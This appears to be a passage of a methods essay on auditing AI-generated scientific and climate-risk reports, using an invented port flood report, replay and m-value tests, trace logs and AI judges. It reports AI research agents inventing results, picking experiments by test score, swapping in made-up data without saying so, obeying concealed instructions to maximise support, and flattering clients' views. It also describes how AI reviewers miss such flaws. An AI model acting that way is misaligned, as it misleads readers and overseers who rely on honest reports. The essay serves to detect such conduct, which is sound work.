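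Another test used data on fast-food restaurants before and after a rise in the minimum wage. GPT-6-Luna had a multiplier of 1.72, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00 and usually declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result. Yet the same model reported 74 false findings in the 100 simulated trials, so an agent that passes on one task could easily fail on another.

### What the correction assumes

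A multiplier estimated from 200 businesses applies to all 2,000 only if the agent selects results the same way in both cases. This could fail if the agent responds to a pattern that is visible in the full data but too faint in a small subsample, and more replays wouldn't fix the problem.

The prompt must also have been final before anyone saw the results. If the port's manager read a draft and asked the AI analyst to take another look, the manager took part in the selection, and re-running only the AI analyst would miss this.

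The agent must accurately report which analysis it ran and correctly judge whether two runs used the same one. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent", and it is an uncomfortable one when the agent's own work is being audited. A stronger model can check those judgments, as they had one do for the restaurant data, and a person can read the code.

The auditor also needs the original prompt, model and settings. Published reports often include none of these, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit.

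Finally, the data must consist of independent units, such as people or businesses. Observations can depend on each other within a unit but not between units, so a study can follow the same person for years. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore exclude time series and spatial data from the method's scope. This rules out much climate data, including the port's tide-gauge record, where each month's sea level is related to the previous month's.

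### When the selected result is weak or null

Understating a risk often means picking an analysis that finds little or nothing. The replay correction doesn't cover this case. It starts from the assumption that there is no real effect, so it protects readers against false findings but not against hidden real effects.

Even in an extreme case, the correction would barely change the p-value. Suppose an AI analyst reports an analysis only when the result is not significant, and this time it reports p = 0.60. If there were no real effect, the analysis would be significant in 5 of every 100 datasets, and the analyst would hide those five. It would report the other 95, and 55 of them would have p-values between 0.05 and 0.60. The corrected p-value is therefore 55/95, or about 0.58. The multiplier is about 0.96, which would suggest almost no selection, although the analyst hides every significant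 result.

An experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues shows a similar weakness. They told agents to follow rules that favoured a positive effect of immigration, in data that contained little sign of one. The original results were far from significant (p = 0.755 and 0.919). The estimated multipliers were 0.94 and 0.99, so the test detected no strong selection even though the rules were selective by design. Unlike Allen and Peterson with the hospital data, Gunsilius and colleagues did not ask an agent to find no effect in any of their experiments.

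Dividing the subsamples at p = 0.05 instead of at the reported p-value might help. The auditor could then see whether the analyst avoids the analysis when its result is significant. The analyst in the extreme example would choose the analysis for all of the nonsignificant subsamples and none of the significant ones. The check would reveal the selection but not correct for it. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated a multiplier at 0.05 for the restaurant data, but they were looking for a preference for significant results, so this use is untested.

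The m-value works better for weak results because it compares them with other analyses instead of with zero. The port's trend of 1.4 mm a year stands out because nearly all the other analyses give a higher trend. But this only works when the defensible analyses mostly agree that there is an effect. In the immigration data, 71% of the estimates were negative, so an estimate of zero would have an m-value of about 2 × 0.29 = 0.58. An analyst who wanted to report no effect could have picked an estimate near zero without getting a suspiciously low m-value.

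| | m-value | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor varies | The analysis | The data |
| What stays the same | The data | The AI analyst and its prompt |
| What the auditor needs | The data and the reported result | The data, code, prompt, model and settings |
| What it can detect | A result that is unusual among defensible analyses | A preference for an analysis when its result is significant |
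| A weak or null result | Covered if most defensible analyses find an effect | Not covered |
| A tide-gauge trend | Covered | Outside its scope |
| An analysis by a person | Covered | Not covered |

The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same result. The immigration finding with a multiplier of 2.42 had an m-value of 0.23, because many of the other analyses also gave negative estimates. GPT-6-Luna had picked its analysis partly for its significance, but the result was still ordinary among the analyses.

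If the port's AI system instead drops the readings since 2016 on every run, whatever they show, its choice doesn't depend on the result. Its selection multiplier would then be 1, even if the replay method worked on tide-gauge data. The trend would still be too low if the new gauge is accurate, and a reader would be more likely to notice that from the m-value than from the multiplier.

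## Testing the system that wrote the report

The m-value can show that the port's trend is unusually low, but not whether the same system would also play down the risk at another port. To find that out, the auditor has to test the system itself by sending it the original request many times, sending altered versions just as many times, and comparing how often each conclusion appears.

### Repeating the same request

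Suppose a system concludes "low risk" in 30% of runs when the request is neutral and in 60% when the client doubts the risk. An auditor who tried each version once would get matching conclusions 46% of the time (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4). Another 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4), only the neutral run would produce "low risk", and the client's doubt would seem to make that conclusion less likely. A single comparison would show the true direction of the effect only 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6).

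Fixing the settings doesn't remove this noise. Many models have a *temperature* setting, which controls how often they pick a less probable next word. At zero, they should nearly always pick the most probable one. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested six models at up to four temperatures, with the instructions given either all at once or in stages. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. The models had to use data on 3,718 government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, to work out how often each department reappointed people and whether that rate depended on the number of appointments.

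Identical requests produced different results even at temperature zero. Much of the variation began in data cleaning. For example, the way a script sorted tied records changed which appointment counted as a person's first. The estimated relationship varied in size and sign. It was not statistically significant in most runs, which matched a human analyst's result, but a few runs could have led to the opposite conclusion. Cui and Alexander therefore recommend running any such analysis many times, with models from at least two providers.

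The models wrote their scripts without seeing any error messages, so an AI analyst that can inspect and correct its work might give more consistent results. The advice is still sound, but repeating an analysis doesn't remove errors that the attempts share. Where the models' reappointment rates differed from the human analyst's, they were almost always lower, so averaging all the attempts would still have given lower rates. Models from two providers can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

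### Changing one thing at a time

The auditor changes only one feature of the request to find out whether it affects the conclusion. The port's auditor might add "Our board thinks the flood risk has been exaggerated" to one version and "Our board thinks the flood risk has been underestimated" to another. If the system's conclusion shifts towards the board's view in both versions, the system is sycophantic. If it shifts only in the first, the system leans towards understatement. An auditor who tested only the first version couldn't tell which bias the system had.

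The auditor can add an irrelevant sentence, such as "Our board meets on Tuesdays", to one version to see how much any addition changes the result. To test tone, the auditor can state the same doubt calmly in one version and angrily in another. Language needs a separate test because the UNESCO and UCL researchers found that accuracy varied between languages.

The provider's influence on a model is worth testing because guesses about it are unreliable. *Do language models favor their home countries?* describes repeated surveys in which four models rated world leaders. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, and higher in Chinese than in English, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very favourably, contrary to Elon Musk's stated views at the time. These models are now old, so their particular ratings matter less than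 the fact that the obvious predictions failed.

The auditor should choose the main comparison before seeing the results, because choosing it afterward would introduce researcher degrees of freedom into the audit itself.

### Nearly 5,000 automated analyses

Bertran and colleagues used this kind of design on AI analysts, with three datasets, four AI models and five sets of instructions. The analysts tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news have political views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate for each question, so disagreements couldn't come from measuring different things. The analysts still chose how to clean the data, which controls to include and which statistical model to fit.

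A separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the transcript of each run. It checked whether the reported numbers matched the code's output and scored the methods and conclusions. The audit was needed because some analysts in trial runs had invented their results, and others had recalled the published football findings instead of analysing the data. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

| Instruction to the AI analyst | Runs that failed the audit |
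|---|---|
| Neutral | 23% |
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Find the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Maximise support at any cost, and don't mention this | 57% |

A larger share of runs supported the hypothesis under the most demanding instruction than under the sceptical one. The gap was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming, with football in between. Excluding failed runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Stating a belief had a modest effect compared with asking for support, as in the immigration experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues. Models given the same instruction also differed widely on football and programming, but less on television news.

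The most demanding instruction included the words "Do not mention this anywhere in your report," and readers of the resulting reports would have had no reason to suspect that the instruction existed.

The experiment has confounds that the table doesn't show. The requests for support replaced the whole neutral prompt and included instructions to use one-sided tests and skip corrections for multiple testing, so the gaps measure the combined effect of these changes. The instruction that the hypothesis was true also mentioned a manuscript for a leading journal, but the sceptical version didn't. The transcripts probably included the instructions, so the auditor may have failed more of the confirmation-seeking runs partly because it had read their instructions.

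The analysts were not told to search for evidence against the hypothesis. An auditor worried about understated climate risk would also need to test the effect of an instruction to do so. Allen and Peterson's hospital data give some evidence on that effect, but nobody has run the full experiment with the opposite instruction on climate records.

### Sixty runs of the port request

Suppose the auditor sends the invented port's request to the system 30 times with neutral wording and 30 times with a sentence saying that the client doubts the risk. The system concludes "low risk" in 9 of the neutral runs and 18 of the others, or 30% and 60%. The difference is 30 points, and its standard error is:

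√(0.30 × 0.70/30 + 0.60 × 0.40/30) = √0.015 ≈ 0.122

The 95% interval is 30 ± 1.96 × 12.2, or about 6 to 54 points. The sentence probably changed the conclusions, but its effect could be small or could outweigh everything else in the request.

More runs would narrow the interval slowly, because halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The table assumes the two percentages stay the same.

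| Runs per version | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±24 points | 6 to 54 |
| 120 | ±12 points | 18 to 42 |
| 480 | ±6 points | 24 to 36 |

For most purposes 120 would be enough. If the whole interval lies above 18 points, the port authority already knows that it can't rely on this system when a client has expressed an opinion, and a more exact figure wouldn't change that.

The auditor needs the reference standard to tell which conclusion is correct, because the comparison doesn't show this. If the standard rules out "low risk", the system was already wrong in 30% of its neutral runs. If "low risk" is right, the system overstated the risk in 70% of its neutral runs, and the doubting client made its answers more accurate only by luck.

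The test also doesn't show what instructions produced the original report. A "low risk" report is twice as likely under the doubting request as under the neutral one (60% against 30%). If the auditor initially considered the two requests equally likely, the odds are now two to one that the prompt included the client's doubts. That is reason enough to ask for the prompt, but it doesn't prove what the prompt said.

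Now suppose the auditor adds 30 runs with a client who fears the risk, and "low risk" appears in 3 of them, or 10%. Fear has lowered the rate by 20 points, while doubt raised it by 30. It's tempting to conclude that the system gives in more readily to doubters. The measure of that asymmetry is:

(60 − 30) − (30 − 10) = 60 + 10 − 2 × 30 = 10 points

Its margin of error is ±39 points, so the data can't support that conclusion. The neutral percentage counts twice in the formula, which doubles the effect of its noise. An auditor who wants to measure a lean as well as sycophancy should therefore add runs of the neutral version first.

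These calculations assume that the runs are independent, so each run needs a new session without stored facts about the user. Otherwise, earlier conversations could influence later ones. It also helps to alternate the neutral requests with the others, because the developer might update the product during the test. Thirty runs of one sentence show only the effect of that sentence. Ten ways of expressing the same doubt, with three runs each, would better show how the system responds to doubting clients in general.

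### Scoring the reports blind

Before the first run, the auditor should write down the rule for which reports count as "low risk". The scorer should then get the reports in random order, without the prompts. A report might still reveal its prompt, for example by opening with a reference to the board's concerns. An assistant can delete such sentences before scoring.

Random scoring mistakes tend to hide an effect. If the scorer misjudges 15% of reports at random, in both directions, a true difference of 30 points shrinks to 30 × (1 − 2 × 0.15), or 21. Biased scoring can create an effect that isn't there, as when the scorer knows which client doubted the risk and expects the system to give in.

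A language model can do the scoring, but switching to a newer one partway through could change the scores. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well successive models judge whether a document is relevant to a search, and found that newer models were not consistently better. With one of the two prompts tested, Gemini Flash peaked at 48% exact agreement with the reference ratings in version 3.6, then declined in versions 3.7 and 3.8. Scoring flood reports is a different task, but the auditor should still use one version throughout and have a person rescore a sample.

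### What developers test

Developers also run mirrored tests, mainly on politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, where the two requests in each pair take opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the model refused. The scores for equal helpfulness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

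The ranking depends partly on the set-up. The Claude models, Grok and Llama were tested with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the scores. The grader also came from one of the competing companies. GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with it on 92% of pairs, which is reassuring. But when the two graders disagreed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A flood report that made balanced, general statements without estimating the risk could pass in the same way.

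OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A GPT-5 model grades the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and amplifying the user's slant. The company's models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because most people aren't asking about politics.

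*Clash of Languages* (2026) extends the method by applying Anthropic's grading rules to requests in different languages, and reports that political neutrality shifts with the language. It also compares how heavily a model hedges on each side of an issue. The port's auditor could do the same by asking for the strongest argument that the risk is high and the strongest argument that it is low, then comparing the caveats. But the side with weaker evidence should have more caveats.

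The main difficulty with applying political tests to science is that they reward equal effort for both sides. That is reasonable when people disagree about values, but the answer to a factual question should follow the evidence and stay the same whoever asks. A model could write equally persuasive essays for and against a flood wall, get a perfect score for even-handedness, and still lower its sea-level estimate for a doubting client. OpenAI's test comes closer to detecting this problem because it checks whether an answer stays objective as the question's slant changes.

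Neither test covers the work that produces a scientific report. OpenAI leaves out web search, which is where a deep research system selects its evidence. Anthropic grades single replies to short prompts, mostly about American politics. Neither test includes analysing a dataset, so a good score is weak evidence of how an AI analyst would treat a tide-gauge record.

### Models that change or disappear

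An auditor can test a system only while it is available. xAI retired Grok 3 on 15 May 2026, according to *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026). Even if the prompts for the 2025 climate paper were published now, nobody could run them on Grok 3 through xAI's official service.

Providers can withdraw models quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models one study measured in late May and early June 2026 had been withdrawn by 17 August. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), trackers put a typical model's life at 6–12 months, down from 18–24. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4 and o1, for shutdown on a single day in October 2026.

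Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its developer had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% on at least one already shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of such models gave an exact version. Without the exact version, a later auditor may not know which system to test, even if it is still running.

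Testing the successor isn't a safe substitute. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found that newer models plan more but score lower on a trait labeled "responsible". Testing the same model through a different product isn't safe either, because a chat app and a direct connection to the model can have different hidden instructions, and a consultancy may have added its own. The port's auditor should use the product that wrote the report, with the same settings, and save the prompts and outputs in case the developer withdraws the product.

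Published findings about slant can also go out of date. Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that only 18.4% of papers evaluating language models stated when the evaluation took place, and that the typical paper tested models weaker than the best available at the time. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) cites a dental study from June 2026 whose newest model was already about 308 days old. Such a study can still be accurate about the models it tested but be a poor guide to current ones. The same is true of the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, whose newest models date from late 2025. An auditor can reuse its design, but should measure the effect again on the system that wrote the report.

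## Reading the logs, and how far human and AI reviewers can be trusted

Repeated runs show how a system usually behaves. To find out what it did while writing one particular report, an auditor needs the *trace log*, the stored record of every step, run and discarded result behind an automated report. Suppose the port authority supplies the log of the invented flood-risk report. The auditor finds four things that the finished text hides:

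| Invented report | Its log |
|---|---|
| "The sea has risen by 1.4 mm a year." | The system calculated twelve trends, from 1.4 to 2.2 mm a year, and discarded eleven. |
| A chapter on average sea level | The system planned to study each year's highest tide, then changed the plan when the first result showed a faster rise. |
| Nothing about unstable ice sheets | A search on ice-sheet collapse returned nine papers, and the system opened none of them. |
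| "A trend below 1.5 mm a year means low risk." | The 1.5 mm threshold first appears after all twelve trends. |

Each of these could have an innocent explanation. For example, the old gauge might have missed some of the highest tides, which would be a good reason to study the average instead. But someone who has only the report wouldn't know that an explanation is needed.

### Four failures in two automated systems

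Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for hidden steps like these in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. They invented a task that the underlying models were very unlikely to have seen. A program had to learn a rule, such as "exactly three triangles", for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. Researchers normally train such a program on one set of data, tune it on a validation set, and keep a test set aside for a single final measurement.

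Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems would choose easy benchmarks by asking them to pick four of 20 datasets with random names. The best existing scores were higher on the easier datasets. When The AI Scientist v2 could see these scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory's choices didn't depend on difficulty. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on a randomly ordered list.

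Data leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training, which inflates the final score. To detect it, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program properly trained and tested on this data could score only about 80% or 70%. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit in one of 20 runs, by one point. The AI Scientist v2 scored 97–100% in four of its 20 runs. Both systems had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data, rather than using the test answers, and some of their papers didn't mention the replacement. This is no more reassuring than leakage, because the reported scores don't measure performance on the supplied test data.

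To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues supplied two equally valid scores, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to those with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one score came out lower. Neither system consistently reported the higher score. When the instructions listed the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the lower of the two. When the colour score was listed first and was lower, Agent Laboratory omitted it in three of ten runs. This looks like favourable reporting, but three runs are too few to support a conclusion. The AI Scientist v2 used neither score in 30–60% of runs, depending on the set-up, and used its own measures instead.

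The clearest failure was selecting experiments after seeing their test scores. Both systems generate several candidate experiments and use an internal scoring step to choose which one to pursue. The researchers assembled sets of five candidates, ranked by their training and validation results, and then reversed the test scores so that the lowest-ranked candidate had the best test score. This shouldn't have changed which candidate the systems chose, because the choice shouldn't depend on the test set.

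| System and candidate | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, strongest candidate | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, weakest candidate | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, strongest candidate | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, weakest candidate | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A paper based on the weakest candidate would contain a real, impressive test score, but nothing in it would reveal that the system had picked the experiment because of that score. Both systems date from 2025 and ran on models that are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

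### How much the log adds

Luo and colleagues then asked an AI reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the four failures. For each failure, the reviewer judged 200 projects, half of which contained that failure, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Failure | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy from the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
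| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the reviewer was practically guessing. It did much better with the logs and code, but it received them together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted examples in the projects. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The 70% figure for selection after the fact might be too low, because the prompt printed in the paper ends by asking about data leakage instead, though that may be only a copying error in the appendix.

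Even with the logs, the reviewer raised many false alarms. It caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would flag 78 of those and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22% of its flags would be right. A flag from a reviewer like this is a good reason to open the log, but it doesn't establish that the project is flawed.

### An order for reading a log

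A log can run to thousands of lines, and *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that the reasoning models record is usually too long for people to review. An auditor with a few hours can learn most from four steps:

1. Read the instructions, including the system prompt and any message the client sent after seeing a draft. Look for a stated belief, a preferred answer or an order to leave something out.
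2. Count the analyses that produced an estimate. Use the record of executed code, because agents miscount their own tests.
3. Find the rule for choosing among those analyses, and check whether the system wrote it before or after seeing the results.
4. Compare the last estimates with the written conclusion.

Reading the logs, the last step, requires the least statistical knowledge and may reveal the most. In the immigration experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, a request for supporting results reversed Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed its estimates. In the log for the invented port, the system's final notes contain the IPCC's central estimate of 0.56 m. The 0.30 m figure first appears in the draft summary, with no calculation or source.

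AI agents sometimes record a problem with their analysis and then ignore it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers removed or reversed the evidence behind a correct answer. When the evidence was removed, Claude agents often reported that the data didn't support an answer and then gave the original answer anyway. When it was reversed, 61% of runs ended with the answer the new evidence supported and 30% with the original answer. An auditor who searches a log for phrases such as "does not support" may find places where the agent wrote that the data didn't support its conclusion.

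Agents neglect evidence so often that neglect alone doesn't prove slant. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 agent runs, mostly on chemistry and materials problems. In 68% of the logs the agent gathered evidence and didn't use it, in 53% it stated a hypothesis without testing it, and in 71% it never revised a belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps and was also one of the three models under study, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But if most logs contain unused evidence, the port's auditor should check which conclusion that evidence supports. Nine unread papers on ice-sheet collapse are a stronger sign of slant if the system read every reassuring paper.

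The auditor should also trust the commands and their outputs more than the system's explanations of them. *Research with AI Agents* cites experiments in which models followed social biases but did not mention them in their written reasoning.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a log format that ties every change in an AI system's beliefs to a specific piece of evidence. The paper reports that an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on recording how the results had changed its beliefs. With the proposed format, the port's auditor could look up which result led the system to treat the readings since 2016 as unreliable. The entry would still be the system's own account, though, and could be a rationalisation.

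### How AI reviewers go wrong

An AI reviewer, often called a *judge*, can read every log in full, but its verdict can depend on the question's wording. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 models mirrored questions, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge would answer yes to one and no to the other. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, contradicted itself on 66% of items, averaged over four tasks, which is worse than answering at random. That rate is for this one model, although Balani and Panda cite it as a rate found in "some models". GPT-5 contradicted itself on 5.8% of items and GPT-5-mini on 5.7%. At either of these lower rates, a judge would contradict itself on about two of 40 claims from the port report, few enough for a person to settle.

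Irrelevant features of the text have a larger effect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested judges with cues such as emotional tone and appeals to authority. Averaged over twelve tests, the cues changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the typical 2026 model, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o from 2024. Newer judges aren't clearly more resistant. A judge might therefore score a calm climate report and an alarming one differently even if both match the evidence equally well.

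AI judges also seem to rarely reject anything. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. The correlation between these ratings and those of three AI judges never exceeded 0.35 on any question, so the best judge accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the experts' ratings. Experts gave weak ideas low ratings, while the judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely helped.

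Novelty is partly a matter of taste, and experts disagree about it, so no judge could match them closely. Counting unreported trends in a log should be easier for an AI judge. The leniency is still worrying because slanted reports usually look acceptable, as the high pass rates in the persona experiments by Miao and colleagues showed.

A judge may also favour work that resembles its own. Bao and colleagues report scores for two judges, and both rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' (6.67 against 4.36 out of 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit four models, including itself. It failed 18% of its own runs and 26–48% of the other models'. Its own work may have been better, and it did fail 48% of its own runs under the most demanding instruction. Using a judge from another company would avoid the doubt about self-preference.

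### How well people agree, and what they cost

Human reviewers are a weaker standard than these comparisons imply. The people who reviewed analyses for Miao and colleagues, without knowing that an AI had produced them, often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.30. That corresponds to two reviewers agreeing on about 60% of analyses. They would have agreed on about 57% if each had passed analyses at random at the actual average rate of 69%. Logs might have helped them, but Luo and colleagues tested the benefit of logs only on an AI reviewer.

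Peer reviewers do little better. Bao and colleagues examined 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When AI judges compared two hypotheses side by side, they matched the experts' preference on novelty 53–61% of the time. The reviewers and the AI judges assessed different material, but the gap between people and AI looks much smaller here than the weak correlations suggest.

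Expert time is also scarce. Bao and colleagues invited the people who wrote 121,640 preprints, and 6,749 took part. They then excluded about 22% of these participants for careless or otherwise poor responses. Reading logs takes far longer than rating five hypotheses. At an hour each, one person would need more than two working years to read the 4,946 transcripts in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues.

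An AI judge costs very little by comparison. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. At the highest price, reading a 200,000-token log (roughly 150,000 words) would cost $1.

### Using AI judges with safeguards

The low cost of AI judges means an auditor can check every run instead of a handful. The judges also usually give the same verdict when they see the same material again. Bertran and colleagues consider automated auditing necessary because a single question allows too many defensible analyses for people to review them all, but they say that how to evaluate the auditors is still an open question.

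A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, and Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts. But when they showed it every pair in both orders, it favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no such preference, so this bias depends greatly on the choice of judge.

The most important safeguard is a sample that a person rechecks. *VADE* (2026) provides a useful model. A finance reviewer and a legal reviewer graded 60 answers, half of which an AI judge had passed, without seeing its rulings. The judge agreed with them on 96.7% of individual items but only 81.7% of whole answers, because one disputed item could change the verdict on an answer. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement on whole answers. A common correction, *Cohen's kappa*, measures how much of the remaining distance the judge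 covers:

κ = (0.817 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.63

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa alongside raw agreement. On one set of human preferences, their judges had raw agreement of 79–85% but kappas of only 0.38–0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, since 85% agreement with a 50% chance rate would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figures exclude pairs that people had called ties, and the kappas may include them.

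The human sample should be reasonably large and include reports the judge passed, because rechecking only flagged reports can't reveal problems the judge missed. If a person rechecks 50 randomly chosen verdicts and agrees with 45, the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The person should also note whether the five disagreements are mostly in one direction, since a judge that mostly misses understatement would hide the slant the auditor is looking for.

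Reviewers need to check tone separately, and *JANUS* (2026) describes a simple way to do it. An AI judge compares each sentence with the fact behind it and scores the wording 1 if it favours an institution's goal, −1 if it works against the goal and 0 if it is neutral. If the port's goal is to reassure investors, a sentence that softens a warning about extreme tides would score 1. The researchers validated the judge's scores by hand.

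A second safeguard is to use several judges, because a score can change when only the judge does (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*). *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how models' answers follow ideological framing, used three judges. All three found the same overall effect, but the share of answers that reversed was 7.8%, 8.4% or 20.5%, depending on the judge. The median of their scores gave 9.8%. A panel can therefore support a claim about the direction of slant more easily than a claim about an exact rate.

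If three judges are each wrong on 20% of reports, a majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Judges from different companies are less likely to make all the same mistakes, but they may have been trained on much of the same text.

The auditor can also ask every judge the same question in opposite forms, such as "Does the conclusion match the estimates in the log?" and "Does the conclusion depart from the estimates in the log?" If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a person should review the case. A judge that gives the same wrong verdict under both wordings will pass this check, and only the human sample can catch that error.

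## Reaching a verdict and what to require of those who publish

The auditor has to decide what an audit's separate findings mean together. A misleading report can result from an isolated error, noise, bias in the system or a person steering it, and each tends to leave a different pattern.

| Explanation | Source check | Re-runs of the analysis | Paired tests | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated error | One or two wrong claims, with no common direction | The figure looks odd until someone fixes one step | The client's opinion makes no difference | One faulty step, such as a wrong unit |
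| Noise | Errors on both sides | The figure is usually ordinary | Conclusions scatter equally under every wording | Choices vary between runs without a pattern |
| Slant in the system | Errors mostly on one side | The figure is often extreme | Neutral runs already lean, or the system follows any client's view | Ordinary instructions, but selective reading or reporting |
| Steering by a person | Errors mostly on one side | The figure is often extreme | Neutral runs lean less than the published report | A preferred answer in the instructions, or a rejected draft |

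Source checks and re-runs give much the same results whether the system itself is slanted or someone steered it, so paired tests and logs are needed to tell which happened. Several explanations can also be true at once, as when a client mentions a doubt and a sycophantic system turns it into a finding.

### The verdict on the port report

In the invented port report, the expected sea-level rise of 0.30 m could be an isolated slip, but that wouldn't explain why the report also softens three warnings and strengthens a reassurance.

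Noise is harder to rule out, because chance could explain each of the auditor's counts on its own. Chance would produce omissions as one-sided as the report's about 11% of the time, and a split in the unsupported claims as uneven as nine to one about 2% of the time. The m-value of the sea-level trend is 0.03.

It's tempting to multiply these three numbers, which gives 0.00007, or about one in 15,000. But multiplying p-values always produces something smaller, even when nothing is wrong. For three independent tests, the chance of getting a product of x or less is:

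x × (1 − ln x + (ln x)²/2)

Here that is about 0.004, or one in 270. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because the tests overlap. A system that never opened the papers on ice-sheet collapse could both omit the topic and make unsupported reassuring claims about it. The auditor should report the three results separately and note that they point in the same direction.

The best evidence doesn't need a probability. The IPCC's central estimate under intermediate emissions is 0.56 m. The report's figure is about half that, with no explanation and no source that supports it. Even if the port authority refuses to release the logs, an auditor of this invented report could write:

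> The report understates the expected sea-level rise, and most of its other errors and omissions also make the risk look smaller. The system that wrote it is more likely to conclude "low risk" when a client doubts the risk. The evidence does not show whether that happened here.

With the logs, the auditor can add that the system calculated twelve trends and reported only the lowest, set its "low risk" threshold after calculating them, and had the 0.56 m estimate in its notes. This counts as selective reporting whether or not anyone intended it.

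Without the prompt, the auditor can't say much about whether the client influenced the report. The system reaches "low risk" twice as often when the client expresses doubt, so a "low risk" conclusion only doubles the odds that the client did so. If the auditor initially thought one client in four expresses doubt, the odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3, a probability of 40%.

A neutral prompt doesn't prove that the client acted fairly either. The client could order ten reports with neutral wording and publish only the most reassuring one, and the log of that run would show nothing wrong. If each report has a 30% chance of concluding "low risk", as in the auditor's neutral runs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

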